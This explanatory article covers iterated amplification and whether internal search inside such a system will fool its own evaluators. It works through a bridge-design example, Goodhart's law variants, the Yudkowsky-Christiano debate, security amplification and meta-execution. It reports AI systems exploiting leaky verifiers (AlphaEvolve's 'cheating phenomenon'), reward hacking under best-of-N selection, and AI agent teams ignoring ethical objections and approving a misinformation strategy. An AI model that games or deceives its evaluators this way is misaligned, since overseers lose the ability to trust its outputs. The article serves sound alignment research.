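# Goodhart pressure from internal search against an amplified system's own evaluator

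## Iterated amplification and the evaluators inside it

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too large for one person to carry out or check. It builds a capable system out of many limited reasoners, which split a problem into parts, solve the parts separately and judge one another's answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) presented the method and some first experiments in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

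Work on iterated amplification starts from the training signal, meaning the labels, scores or demonstrations a model learns from. A program can score a game of Go and people can label photographs, but nobody can readily score a transit plan or an economic policy, because one person cannot take in enough of the problem to judge it and the real results arrive years later. Developers therefore tend to train on something they can measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. A model that optimizes this measure hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

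Iterated amplification aims to supply a better signal by combining small judgements that people can make. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, the method assumes that a person can break a task into clearly smaller ones and can do the smallest ones unaided. For instance, the task of defending a computer network can be split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest tasks might be judging whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

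### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Iterated amplification trains a model X with the help of a human expert H. In the amplification step, H receives a question and writes a subquestion for a copy of X to answer. H reads the reply, writes another subquestion, and after a fixed number of these composes a final answer. Christiano and colleagues write this combination of H and copies of X as Amplify^H(X). In the distillation step, X trains on the resulting questions and final answers until it can give such answers without subquestions. The improved X then assists H in the next round.

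X starts out answering at random, so at first H with X's help does no better than H alone. X then learns to answer the simple questions that H can answer without help. H can use those answers to handle slightly harder questions, so X's training target changes as X improves. H does little of this work, because a second model learns to imitate how H asks subquestions and combines the answers, and that model generates X's training data. Even the "human" nodes are therefore mostly learned models, with whatever mistakes they picked up in training.

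The 2018 experiments tested whether this loop is stable, using five toy problems and a hand-written algorithm in the role of H. In one problem, the model had to work out where an item ends up after dozens of applications of the same shuffle. The algorithm split this into two successive runs of half as many applications each. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. The loop needed between 6,000 and 24,000 worked decompositions per task, while ordinary supervised training took tens of millions of examples. This is decent evidence that the loop is stable. It has little bearing on whether anything can fool the evaluators in a tree, because the algorithm was built to split the problems correctly and no part of the set-up searched for answers it would rate highly.

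*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program in which a search over moves outplays the network alone and the network then learns to copy the search. But the rules of Go decide who won, whereas in iterated amplification the standard for a good answer exists only in how H splits questions and combines replies, so no outside score will correct the tree if it misjudges something. The summary also says that for the finished AI to stay aligned with the user, as hoped, any components that do not come from training, including search, must preserve alignment too.

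If distillation were perfect and the rounds never stopped, each assistant would answer exactly as H would with the help of such an assistant. Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It consists of a human who can put questions to copies of the same human, each of whom can do the same, without end. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, where a model M and its amplified version Amp(M) give the same answers. HCH appeals to Hubinger because it contains only people, and designers can tell people what to do. Reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so HCH is a theoretical limit, and any real system is a finite tree of imperfect copies.

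### A bridge, worked through a small tree

Suppose a city asks such a system for the best design for a new bridge. This example is modeled on a decomposition that Christiano and colleagues sketch for comparing two transit systems, with separate subquestions about usefulness, cost and possible risks. A small tree for the bridge might look like this.

| Node | Question it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
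| Root | Which design should the city build? | Splits up the question and reports the winner |
| Proposer | What would be a good design for this site? | Writes candidate designs |
| Judge | How good is this design, from 0 to 100? | Combines the three answers below into a grade |
| Cost node | What would this design cost to build and maintain? | Answers the judge |
| Traffic node | How many people would it serve, and how well? | Answers the judge |
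| Strength node | Would it carry its load in high wind? | Answers the judge |

The evaluator here is the judge together with the three nodes that advise it. In the simplest version, the proposer writes three designs, the judge grades them, and the root reports the best. The root introduces internal search by changing one instruction, asking the proposer for 1,024 designs instead of three, but each node's job stays the same.

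Suppose the strength node reads only a short summary of each design and consistently overrates any design whose summary cites a wind-tunnel test, even a test of some other deck. This is a blind spot, a class of inputs that an evaluator consistently misjudges. Suppose also that one design in 500 combines a flimsy deck with an irrelevant test. Such a design tends to rank first because it looks strong and its flimsy deck makes it cheap by saving steel. The chance that at least one appears is about 0.6 percent among three candidates and about 87 percent among 1,024. This can happen even if the proposer intends no deception. The root cannot catch the mistake because it sees only the grades, not the wind-tunnel report.

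### Copying the tree or winning its approval

Distillation comes in two forms. Imitative amplification trains the model to give the answer that the amplified system would give, so the model learns to output the bridge that the tree chose. Approval-based amplification trains it to give the answer that the amplified system would rate most highly, so it learns to output bridges that earn high grades.

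The 2018 experiments used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward from the amplified system and train X to maximize it. Hubinger points out that the two forms of training have different limits. Imitation tends towards HCH, while approval tends towards a tree in which humans alternate with models, and each model maximizes the approval of the human and the older models beneath it. Hubinger thinks it is hard to guarantee anything about such a tree, because the models may win approval with bad ideas that sound convincing. They may also come up with good ideas that no human would have had, since recognizing a good idea is often easier than producing one. If the human writes an answer first, and the grade measures only how close the model's answer is to it, the approval-based limit is HCH again.

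William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, compares two training updates to argue that imitation does not keep the search for approval out of the tree. Both updates use a model M1 and an amplified version of it, M2, which can answer the question "How good is answer X to Y?"

1. In the imitative update, the system starts from M1's own answer, samples many alternatives, asks M2 to grade each and keeps the highest. M1 then trains to reproduce the winner.
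2. In the approval-based update, M1 gives an answer, M2 grades it, and training raises the probability of that answer in proportion to the grade. This is a standard form of reinforcement learning.

With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both updates arrive at the same place, the answer that M2 grades highest out of all possible answers.

In the comments, Rohin Shah objected that the first update is really reinforcement learning by random search, and that true imitation would run the amplified system on the question and copy its output. Wei Dai added that if the amplified system searches only a little, a faithful copy should search only a little too. William_S answered that the human the model imitates may do anything, including start a search over all possible answers. Instructions could forbid that, but someone would have to define a safe limited search, and the system would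 have to stay capable under the restriction.

The objection and the reply are compatible. Approval-based training applies pressure towards high grades whether or not any node's instructions call for a search. Imitative training applies only as much of this pressure as the instructions call for, so designers can reduce it by changing them. But instructing the root to choose among 1,024 bridge designs increases the pressure again, and the distilled model will learn to produce designs like the ones selected.

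The judge grades a design before anybody builds it, which gives some protection. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 essay, rejects iterated amplification as a dead end but argues that this idea is partly worth keeping. An agent that maximizes the evaluation a person will give later has a reason to deceive that person, whereas an agent that submits its plans to the person's present judgement drops any plan to brainwash the judge, because such a plan gets a low mark. This helps when the harm shows in the plan, but not with the flimsy bridge, where the description itself misleads the strength node. The essay also concedes that no human could inspect as many plans as required. A learned substitute has to do it, and its judgement may differ from the human's.

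### Goodhart's law between nodes

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) restates the law for optimizers as the claim that optimization amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

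Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model a chooser who cares about a goal G but can see only a measure M, and accepts every option whose score on M meets a threshold c. In the bridge tree, G is the real quality of a design and M is the judge's grade. A larger search effectively raises c. The link between M and G can then fail in four ways.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If M equals G plus a random error, the options with the highest M will tend to have both high G and a large error in their favour. When one node grades another's work, the winning bridge owes part of its grade to a chance error by the judge. *Embedded Agency* calls this form the easiest to beat, because a chooser who knows how noisy the grades are can discount them.

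Extremal Goodhart arises when selection reaches options unlike those on which M and G were correlated. A judge trained on ordinary bridges may grade them well but be unable to assess a structure unlike any that engineers have drawn. The correlation can break down abruptly, which makes the failure harder to predict.

Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the measure. Suppose sound bridge designs usually come with long safety reports because careful engineers produce both. A proposer that pads its reports raises its grade without improving the bridge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a close parallel, in which a learned grader learns to reward length because long answers tend to be informative, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better.

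Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goal. A proposer that favoured some feature could submit only designs that combine it with qualities the judge rates highly, so that any design the judge chose would serve the proposer's goal. The 2022 paper describes this as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak for such strategies, and it cautions against extrapolating its results to models capable of them.

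### Selection pressure in bits

How much damage any of these does depends partly on how hard the search selects. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* measures this in bits. The score is the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good and log₂(8/2) = 2.

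In internal search, the evaluator itself ranks the candidates. Keeping the best of N candidates applies at most log₂ N bits of optimization pressure, which is 10 bits for 1,024 candidates and about 20 for a million, and less if several candidates tie for first place. Each further bit requires doubling the number of candidates. A proposer that learns from the evaluator's grades during the search can find an equally rare design in fewer tries, so the number of candidates understates the pressure from that kind of search.

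Selecting on the judge's grade selects partly for the judge's error. In the regressional case, suppose that true quality and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The highest-graded of 16 candidates (4 bits of selection) will then average about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, and the highest-graded of 1,024 (10 bits) about 2.3. On average, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error in both cases, but the longer search still finds a better bridge. The flimsy deck is different because the error is systematic and attaches to designs that really are worse, so more selection makes the search more likely to find one.

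Wei Dai raised this worry with William_S in the same comment thread, arguing that if M2 has weaknesses and training goes on long enough, it should eventually sample an answer that exploits them, and M1 will learn to give that answer. William_S agreed, and thought the problem affected both forms of amplification. Yudkowsky has made a similar objection to the whole approach, while Christiano has looked to security amplification, which combines reasoners so that the group is harder to fool than any member. They disagree about whether a search for approval inside the tree will find the evaluators' errors. The bridge example leaves this question open because it assumed a blind spot from the start.

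## The case that internal search will fool the evaluators

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) contains the best-known argument that a search inside the tree will fool its evaluators. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it as a series of objections, which Christiano answered in the text and again in a long comment thread.

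Much of the argument depends on the nodes being weak. As Yudkowsky understood the scheme, each node would work for at most a day, because nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month. The nodes might also be less able than an average person, so Yudkowsky gives them an IQ of 90. Christiano had once described such a system as people who live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with no idea of the whole.

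Yudkowsky doubted that such a group could do advanced work by understanding it. Suppose the members know arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, and their task is to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. The only way he could see for them to succeed was to follow simple rules that together run an AI program none of them understands. A large enough group might run a genetic algorithm, which makes variations on its best candidates so far and keeps the highest scorers, with the members' own approval as the score. He expected that anything much smarter than the members, if trained to make them report high approval, would by default "hack the IQ 90 one-day humans, who are not secure systems".

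Hacking a person here means finding an input, such as a persuasive false argument, that leads them to approve an answer that does not deserve it. Yudkowsky grants that the problem is less severe if the nodes are capable people with long lives, and he thinks a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things. His objection applies to the short-lived, limited nodes that the training method seems to require.

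### Aligned parts and unaligned wholes

The argument depends on the premise that well-meaning nodes can make up a harmful system. Yudkowsky supports this premise by reversing a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, and he concluded that the room does not understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand it, and that this leaves the person inside powerless. They could not use the room to order a dish they like, because they cannot tell which symbols would do it.

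Good intentions have the same problem, because a kind person prevents only the harms they can recognize. If kind people operate the parts of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time, their kindness does not affect the computation. Even if they were allowed to write different symbols, they would not know which ones would avert a harm. The problem is milder in the bridge tree, where every node may aim for a safe bridge. The strength node would object to a flimsy deck if it saw one, but it sees only a summary that cites a wind-tunnel test.

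Recent experiments with teams of AI agents give the premise some support. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the same model alone and as a team with assigned roles. They used 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics, ten of them consulting briefs based on US federal enforcement cases. Teams built from Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics gap was 2.27 points on a seven-point scale even after the researchers removed cases where a model refused the task. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

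The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, left out ethical concerns that a single agent working on the whole problem always raised. When some agents objected by email, the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one software task, an agent devised a strategy that recommended as much misinformation as possible and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent approved it, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

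That last case is a failure of an internal evaluator, but no part of the team was searching for approval, so the experiment bears on Yudkowsky's premise more than on the conclusion. The effect also varies by task and model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to less than 0.01 in a task about treating hospital patients, but stayed at 0.14 in a task about recommending news. OpenAI's GPT models showed a gap in only some scenarios. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, likewise found that interaction among language models can magnify their individual biases or even overturn their individual preferences, and that these effects change unpredictably with group size. Designers therefore cannot infer the behavior of a tree from the behavior of its nodes,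 though the tree will not necessarily behave worse.

Ordinary companies are some evidence against the more pessimistic reading. One commenter on Yudkowsky's critique observed that companies do work no single employee could do, yet misbehave only moderately, because their executives have a fair overview of the whole operation. Small teams of people also have limited power to do damage. A designer could give the upper nodes of an amplification tree a similar overview, but the root of the bridge tree has none because it receives only grades.

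### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepted much of the objection. He agreed that aligned agents can implement unaligned optimization, and that the scheme would then be back where it started. But he thought misalignment results from specific optimization pressures in a system, and his case for amplification did not rest on aligned parts making an aligned whole. He hoped to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding such optimization, and repeat the process. He wrote that amplification works only if capability can grow without unaligned optimization. He took his disagreement with Yudkowsky to be about whether cognitive work can be decomposed.

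A commenter accused Christiano of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment, when even ordinary employees have interests that differ from their employers'. Christiano answered that removing it was a goal, and listed several sources of pressure that he was still struggling with. People may optimize deliberately to stay competitive, and may be unable to align what they build. Harmful goal-directed planning may arise in some nodes. Ideas may also undergo selection as they spread through the tree, since an idea that gets nodes to pass it on will spread whether or not it is true.

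Decomposition determines whether anyone in the tree can object to a bad design. If the nodes can split "Is this design sound?" into questions that each of them understands, a bad design has to get past somebody who understands the flawed part. If they can't, the nodes become what the comment thread calls "human transistors", and a harmful result can pass through all of them unnoticed.

Tasks that are hard to decompose can also lead a system to use search. For example, people sometimes solve a problem with a flash of insight that they cannot break into steps. Christiano suggested that a tree could replace the insight with a brute-force search over many guesses, but conceded that this search "may e.g. turn up an attack on the solution-evaluating process". He and Yudkowsky agree about this danger but disagree about whether the nodes can evaluate the guesses securely. Christiano thinks that depends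 partly on whether evaluation itself can be decomposed.

Commenters in the thread debated where decomposition stops working. One thought 100,000 scientists working for a week each could plausibly match one scientist working for a year. But he or she thought ten million scientists working for ten minutes each could not match one scientist's week unless they acted as transistors, because ten minutes, unlike a week, is too short to absorb what others have found and add to it. Christiano replied that a group can hold knowledge that no member holds. One node can keep track of constraint A on a theory and another of constraint B, while others refer to "the theory that satisfies both". Another commenter objected that hard problems often have so much accumulated context that each new scientist would spend the whole week catching up. Christiano said the full tree did not need to be efficient, because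 a trained model stands in for nearly all of it, and asked for examples of knowledge that cannot be distributed.

He expected experiments to settle much of this, with good demonstrations in one or two years. Two years later, he told a reader that progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. The thread therefore does not resolve the main disagreement, and a slow start is weak evidence about what decomposition can eventually achieve.

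In the essay *In defense of maximization*, Christiano considers a system that picks the action an overseer would approve of most if it came up for review. He grants that approval is only a proxy for good consequences, which are what people care about, but he thinks the resulting concerns are probably not deal-breakers.

### Selection without a deceiver

Picking the candidate with the highest grade favors candidates that the evaluator happens to overrate. Yudkowsky's talk of hacking suggests a cunning optimizer that has studied its evaluators. Such an optimizer would make the problem worse, but the argument doesn't depend on one.

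Yudkowsky's essay *Goodhart's Curse* shows that this effect is worse when some errors are larger than others. In its example, five options are worth $10 each, and the chooser's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth minus $20 each, and the errors have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad options will have the highest estimate about 90 percent of the time. Choosing by estimated value therefore favors the options that the chooser understands least. A judge that grades familiar bridges accurately and strange ones erratically will tend to give its top grade to a strange one.

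A systematic error is harder to correct than these random ones, and even a very rare one matters in a large search. Suppose that one candidate in a million fools the evaluator and outscores every good answer. If the proposer draws candidates independently and cannot distinguish these candidates from the rest, the chance that the highest-scoring of N candidates fools the evaluator is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

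| Candidates searched | Selection pressure, at most | Chance that the winner fools the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 23.3 bits | over 99.99% |

Every node in this example does its job honestly, and only the number of candidates changes from row to row. Testing could easily miss the problem. A developer who tried the system with 100 candidates per question would see it fail about once in 10,000 questions, and might reasonably conclude that the evaluator was sound. With a million candidates per question, the same evaluator would fail on most questions.

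Search has already exploited flawed evaluators in a working system, AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to write variations on the best programs found so far and ordinary code to run and score each one. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in leaky verifiers. A verifier would leak, for instance, if it checked that a function is positive only at a grid of points, because it would pass a function that dips below zero between them. A program that produces such a function scores well and survives, even though nothing in the system has represented the idea of cheating.

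AlphaEvolve's evaluators are short programs that people can inspect and repair, whereas an amplification tree's evaluators are learned imitations of human judgement. That makes the example rather worrying for a tree. But the overall record shows that a strong search against an imperfect evaluator can produce excellent results, at least where people can check them afterwards.

### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

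The percentages in the table follow from the set-up, so any doubts must be about its assumptions. It assumes that some candidates can fool the evaluator, that the proposer can generate them, that they score higher than good answers, and that the evaluator does not improve as the search grows.

Fooling candidates almost certainly exist for open-ended questions. Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run the program to see whether it works, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to broadcast phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem, because the evaluator can verify X but wants an answer optimized for X alone. Stuart Armstrong's "siren worlds", which look ideal on inspection but are not, apply a similar idea to entire futures. Fooling candidates are less likely to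 exist for tasks with a complete check. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, though someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant.

Yudkowsky concedes that an exact imitation of a person would have only that person's properties, including any hidden side effects. A system of exact imitations of careful engineers might therefore almost never propose a bridge optimized to mislead. But Yudkowsky thinks exact imitation is harder to achieve than superior ability, and Christiano agrees that the scheme cannot depend on it. Careful engineers also make plausible mistakes, and a large enough search will turn up proposals that contain them.

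The figure of one in a million is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the true rate were one in a trillion, a search over a million candidates would find one that fools the evaluator only about once in a million searches. But a search guided by the evaluator's grades can find such a candidate much faster than random sampling. Suppose a candidate fools the evaluator only if it has 20 particular features, each of which appears independently in half of all candidates. About one candidate in a million has all 20. If each feature raises the grade a little, a search can start from any candidate, change one feature at a time and keep the changes that help. It will reach a fooling candidate within 21 grades. If the grade rises only when all 20 features are present, this method fails. The rarity of fooling candidates therefore gives much less protection against Yudkowsky's genetic algorithm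 than against random sampling, provided that the search can approach the evaluator's errors in steps.

The assumption that candidates which fool the judge outscore good ones is easier to challenge. Suppose the judge can only accept or reject, and it accepts both kinds. If one candidate in 100 is good and one in a million fools the judge, about one accepted candidate in 10,000 is bad. That proportion is the same whether the search covers a thousand candidates or a billion, so extra search no longer does any harm.

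This reassurance fades on hard problems. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, gives the general formula. Let α be the chance that a candidate is correct and ε the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

With ε at one in a thousand and a problem that the model solves half the time, about 0.1 percent of accepted answers are wrong. If the model solves the problem only once in 10,000 tries, the share is 91 percent. The number of candidates does not appear in the formula, but it affects how often the system returns an answer. A search over 100 candidates for the harder problem would find nothing acceptable about 90 percent of the time, and the system could report that it had failed. A search over 10,000 would almost always return an answer, usually a wrong one.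 The paper therefore describes large-scale sampling as a "probability amplifier" for answers that a smaller search would have filtered out. Amplification is meant to answer questions that are too hard for one person, so the main concern is low values of α.

When a judge gives grades, the outcome depends on which answers score highest. Good answers may score well, but a worthless answer may score higher still. Yudkowsky admits in *Goodhart's Curse* that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the effect. He grants that picking the highest score works well when quality and score are jointly normal, as in the earlier bridge calculation, and contrasts this with an AI that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but covering the world in microscopic smiley faces would produce far more.

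In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study systems that keep the highest-scoring of N samples. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true quality of the chosen sample either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their theorem also allows the other patterns. Quality rises and then falls in the one-in-a-million example, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for accuracy on school mathematics problems under ordinary best-of-N selection. The pattern is therefore a real danger for a tree, but the mathematics of selection alone does not make it certain.

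Finally, the table holds the evaluator fixed while the search grows by a factor of 100,000. A tree could spend some of its extra computation on judging instead. To search a million candidates with the same 0.01 percent risk as a search over 100, it would need an evaluator that only one candidate in ten billion can fool. In general, to keep the risk constant, the fraction of candidates that fool the evaluator has to halve each time the search doubles. Unlike AlphaGo's search, a search for approval has no outside score to show whether the evaluator is improving fast enough.

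A crude way to reduce how often the evaluator is fooled is to reject anything it does not understand. This would also reject many of the ideas people would want such a system to produce. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* gives the mock example of a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", which an evaluator modeled on present-day people could not grade. Christiano would instead make the evaluator more capable. He points out that the process that evaluates a proposal can be much larger than the search that found it. In Yudkowsky's genetic algorithm example, however, the nodes doing the evaluation still have an IQ of 90 and a single day to live.

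## The case that amplification makes evaluators harder to fool

Christiano replies to Yudkowsky that a group of limited nodes can be much harder to fool than any one of them. He proposed this idea, called security amplification, in 2016 and roughly formalized it in 2018. It starts with a policy A, which is anything that turns inputs into responses, such as a person or a model trained to imitate that person. The task is to combine many copies of A, which might take a second to respond, into a much more secure policy A⁺, which might take a day. A policy is more secure when it is harder to find an input on which it behaves badly.

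Christiano uses "bad behavior" to mean failing to do even roughly what people want, whether because of a trick, a threat or a bug in the software that presents the question. He assumes that everyone has many such weak points and that a model trained to imitate a person will too. Like Yudkowsky, he expects that searching hard for approval will find them.

But Christiano thinks the group can hide its members' weak points from an attacker. If it can, and if distillation then produces a fast model that is as secure as the slow group, developers can repeat the process and remove more weaknesses each time, without having to make the individual agents any smarter. A weak agent may never think of a good bridge design, but if it is very hard to fool, it can still grade the designs that a much stronger search finds. Security amplification would let weak, well-meaning agents supply the reward for an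 extensive search. In 2016 Christiano considered this one of the most plausible ways to get the benefits of such a search safely.

Each amplification step has to multiply the difficulty of an attack. Attack complexity is the number of bits of selection pressure needed to find an input that makes the evaluator fail. If fooling A takes a million random tries and fooling the amplified A⁺ takes two million, the evaluator has gained one bit. If each step added only a fixed thousand tries, a search could overcome that by running slightly longer. The initial A must also be fairly secure, because more copies of A will probably not help if random inputs often make it fail. Christiano thinks people are secure enough to start from, because other people cannot reliably exploit them.

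Wei Dai, discussing an early version of the idea with Christiano, doubted that anyone could make a system this robust. Wei Dai knew of two ways to secure a computer system: prove that it is secure, or find its weaknesses before an attacker does. A proof would need a formal definition of what the attacker can do, and searching for weaknesses fails against an attacker even slightly smarter than the defenders. Red teams, which attack a system on its developers' behalf, are limited by their own abilities in the kinds of weakness they can find. They also learn from people what counts as a catastrophe, so they will miss any that people do not recognize.

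Christiano hoped to avoid this problem by making weaknesses harder to reach, without having to identify them first. He added that the process would remove only weaknesses that come from the human overseer. Weaknesses that the learning process introduces would remain, and almost every node in a trained tree is a learned model.

### Meta-execution

Christiano's proposed mechanism is called meta-execution. Its nodes exchange messages, each containing a short text and pointers to other messages or nodes. A pointer is a label, such as [purple], for something the node has not seen. A node can view what a pointer refers to, start a new node, send another node a message and read the answer, or finish by writing its own reply. Each view or message uses one operation from a fixed budget, and a node that asks for help must hand over part of its share.

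This lets a node work on something without reading it. It can ask for the list [purple] to be sorted and receive the reply that the sorted version is [black], without seeing either list. In the bridge tree, the judge could receive the question "Is [design] sound?", where [design] points to a 200-page proposal. It might ask one node to list the main parts and another how [deck] behaves in high wind. No node reads the whole proposal, so none sees all of a persuasive case that builds up over ten pages.

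Someone who wants to corrupt the judge controls only the proposal. The nodes decide how to describe it to one another and try to pass on only what the next node can handle safely, so an attack has to survive their descriptions. An internal search may involve no attacker, only a proposer trying many designs, but a misleading design will still win only if it misleads after the nodes have broken it into parts.

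Meta-execution might also help with extremal Goodhart, where selection reaches candidates unlike any the judge has learned to grade. Christiano told one critic that security amplification has to break unfamiliar inputs down, after enough steps, into subtasks that resemble the training data. A judge who could not assess a bizarre bridge as a whole might still be able to answer ordinary questions about its steel, its supports and the wind.

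Christiano later added a note to the 2016 proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that meta-execution clearly cannot work on its own. The proposal therefore needs something more, and most of his later work is an attempt to find it.

In 2018 he offered prizes for criticism of his approach, and one entrant pointed out that meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning that suitable nodes could use it to run any program. They could keep a Turing machine's tape behind one pointer and the position of its head behind another. A hostile input could then amount to a program, which the nodes would run one harmless step at a time. The entrant compared this to return-oriented programming, a hacking technique in which attackers who cannot add their own code string together fragments of code that the program already contains.

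The entrant granted that not every tree built this way would be exploitable, but expected any tree flexible enough to answer general questions to be Turing complete, because systems so often become Turing complete by accident.

This is Yudkowsky's version of the Chinese room, except that an attacker writes the rulebook. Secure trees may still be possible, because ordinary computers can also run any program, and some handle hostile inputs well by keeping data separate from instructions. That separation would be harder in a tree of language-using nodes, since the proposal it examines and the instructions it follows are both written in English.

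William Saunders, who took part in the earlier exchange about imitation as William_S, suggested adding a case where designers accept that the tree is Turing complete and rely on harmful inputs being hard to find. Showing each node very little may then make those inputs harder to notice, which is similar to why the flimsy bridge passed. The tree could therefore be less secure overall even though each node is more secure.

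### A measure of attack complexity

In his 2018 argument, Christiano defines an attack more narrowly, as a sequence of messages that makes a node stop being corrigible, so a question that leads a node into an honest mistake doesn't count. A corrigible node in this setting is honest, volunteers useful information and follows instructions.

Suppose that queries have some measure of complexity, and that nodes split each query into simpler ones until they reach complexity k₀, where they can't split further. Let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single node. If k₀ is lower than kₐ, the group can safely take an input of complexity kₐ, because each node sees only pieces simpler than that. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a single node. A group made of such groups would be even harder to attack.

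To define complexity, Christiano imagines choosing a query at random by various harmless strategies. He might type a random string, ask about an event in his life, or flip coins to work down through a hierarchy of topics. Half the time he would choose a random query in this way and then take one of the subqueries that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability of ending up with query Q, the complexity of Q is

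k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, a query that comes up once in 1,024 draws from µ has a complexity of 10 bits. For a process that produces queries at random with probabilities η(Q), complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any query. If a search draws 1,024 queries from µ and keeps the one with the highest grade, no query becomes more than 1,024 times as likely as it was under µ, so the search has a complexity of at most 10 bits. Search pressure and attack complexity are therefore in the same units.

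The next step is to show that splitting makes queries simpler. Suppose that every query leads to N subqueries, and that Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the queries that could lead to a particular subquery Q′. The random process uses the subquery strategy half the time and picks each of the N subqueries equally often, so

µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Q′ is simpler than each of these parent queries if no parent holds more than 1/(2N) of their combined probability. Informally, the subquery alone must not be enough to identify its parent. "When did [a] happen?" easily meets this condition, since it could come from asking whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression or whether [a] resulted from the Spanish flu. If N is 16, the limit is 1/32, so a subquery must omit about 5 bits of information about its parent.

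Suppose one of 16 subqueries about a bridge is how a steel deck of a certain depth behaves in high wind. If all the designs that lead to this subquery are equally likely, the formula guarantees the following.

| Designs that lead to this subquery | Share of each | Complexity compared with the original query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Up to 5 bits higher |
| 32 | 1/32 | No higher |
| 1,024 | 1/1,024 | At least 5 bits lower |
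| 1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 | At least 15 bits lower |

A subquery that quotes the whole design belongs in the first row. Passing it to another node does nothing for security.

Christiano wrote that there was "no way that this is the right definition", and he expected somebody to find a better one. One difficulty is that −log µ measures how many tries a blind search needs, and a search guided by the evaluator's grades may need far fewer. A blind search also succeeds sooner when there are many attacks to find. If the simplest attack has a complexity of 40 bits but a million attacks are equally simple, a blind search will find one after about a million tries, the same number it would need to find a single 20-bit attack.

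The bridge tree points to a more basic problem. About one design in 500 (9 bits) fools the strength node with a short, ordinary summary that leaves out the important fact. A subquery may discard part of an elaborate attack, but it may also discard the information the node needed to notice a flaw. Because the strength node remains honest, under the 2018 definition it has not been attacked. It has still failed under the broader 2016 definition, and at a level of complexity where the argument needs every node to be safe already.

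### Low-bandwidth oversight

The complexity needed for an attack on one person is an empirical question. Christiano considered a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist briefed on every danger anyone can think of. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce about 2 million. He suspected that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If they found them 50 times as often, their 2 million queries would be equivalent to 100 million random ones. He thought it would be easy to test this many, and said he would be surprised if the test found an attack on a careful overseer.

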